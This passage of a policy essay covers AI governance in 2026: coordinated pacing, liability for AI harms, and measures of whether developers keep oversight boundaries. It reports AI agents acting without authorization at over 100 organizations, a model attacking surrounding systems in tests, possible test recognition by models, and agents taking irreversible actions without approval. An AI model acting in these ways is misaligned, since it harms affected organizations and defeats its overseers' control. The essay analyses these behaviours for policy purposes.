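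Shared rules would remove much of the penalty for being careful. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants tools for coordinating across companies and countries. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI's appeal for others to help. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders object to the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own.

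All three of Anthropic's adjectives matter. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so a government probably has to be involved. Each company also needs proof that the others are complying, because one that secretly kept training would gain from the others' pause. A rule that covered only American companies would leave out developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. Amodei's plan includes working with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledges that China's cooperation would be hard to get. A rule that didn't cover everyone could still be useful if it covered all the companies with a large lead, because they could slow down together without losing customers to one another.

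Liability would make developers pay for the harm their AIs cause, and it doesn't require rivals to agree. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage. Its expected bill is $50 million a year, so a monitor that halves the chance saves it $25 million and is worth buying for anything less. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion, its expected loss is $10 million, and the monitor saves it only $5 million. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance.

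A victim also has to know whom to sue. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there may be victims nobody knows about. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and some of them might never have found out otherwise. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but by late August no European authority had publicly reported receiving a report about the summer's incidents. Liability is even less effective against harm from open-weight models that strangers run, and it does almost nothing to protect people who slowly lose their judgment by following good advice.

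### Signs that distance is eroding or holding

A developer can have good reason to reduce distance. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. If that difference is real and Astra didn't just recognize the test, giving Astra somewhat more freedom is reasonable. The reason for moving a boundary matters, and a developer can make it visible by publishing the conditions for moving it in advance, much as Anthropic set criteria for its engineering teams.

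The internet bans of October 2026 will provide an early test. If OpenAI and Anthropic restore access after outside evaluators have confirmed that monitors catch planted violations, the bans will have served their purpose. Restoring it because a rival has released a better model would mean that competition is weakening developers' commitment to distance.

The cost of monitoring is informative only if readers also know how much activity is monitored. A fall from 20 percent to 5 percent would be very good if cheaper monitors still covered the same activity, but bad if the company had stopped monitoring three quarters of it. Embedded evaluators could check both figures without publishing anything sensitive.

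Another useful measure is the time between finding a dangerous ability and deciding that a model is safe to release. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and said on 1 September that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Less than four weeks could be enough if most of the work was already under way. It is probably too short if the interval keeps shrinking while each new model is more capable and evaluators keep finding serious flaws afterwards.

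For products, the best measure would be how often agents take irreversible actions, such as making payments or sending messages, without anyone's approval, and how much harm follows. Companies already have the records. They could also report how many users changed the default settings, since a default that lets the agent act freely is the company's choice more than the user's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, so neither has yet had to hold back while the other pulled far ahead. It would be much stronger evidence if one of them kept a boundary in place for several months while losing customers to a rival without one.
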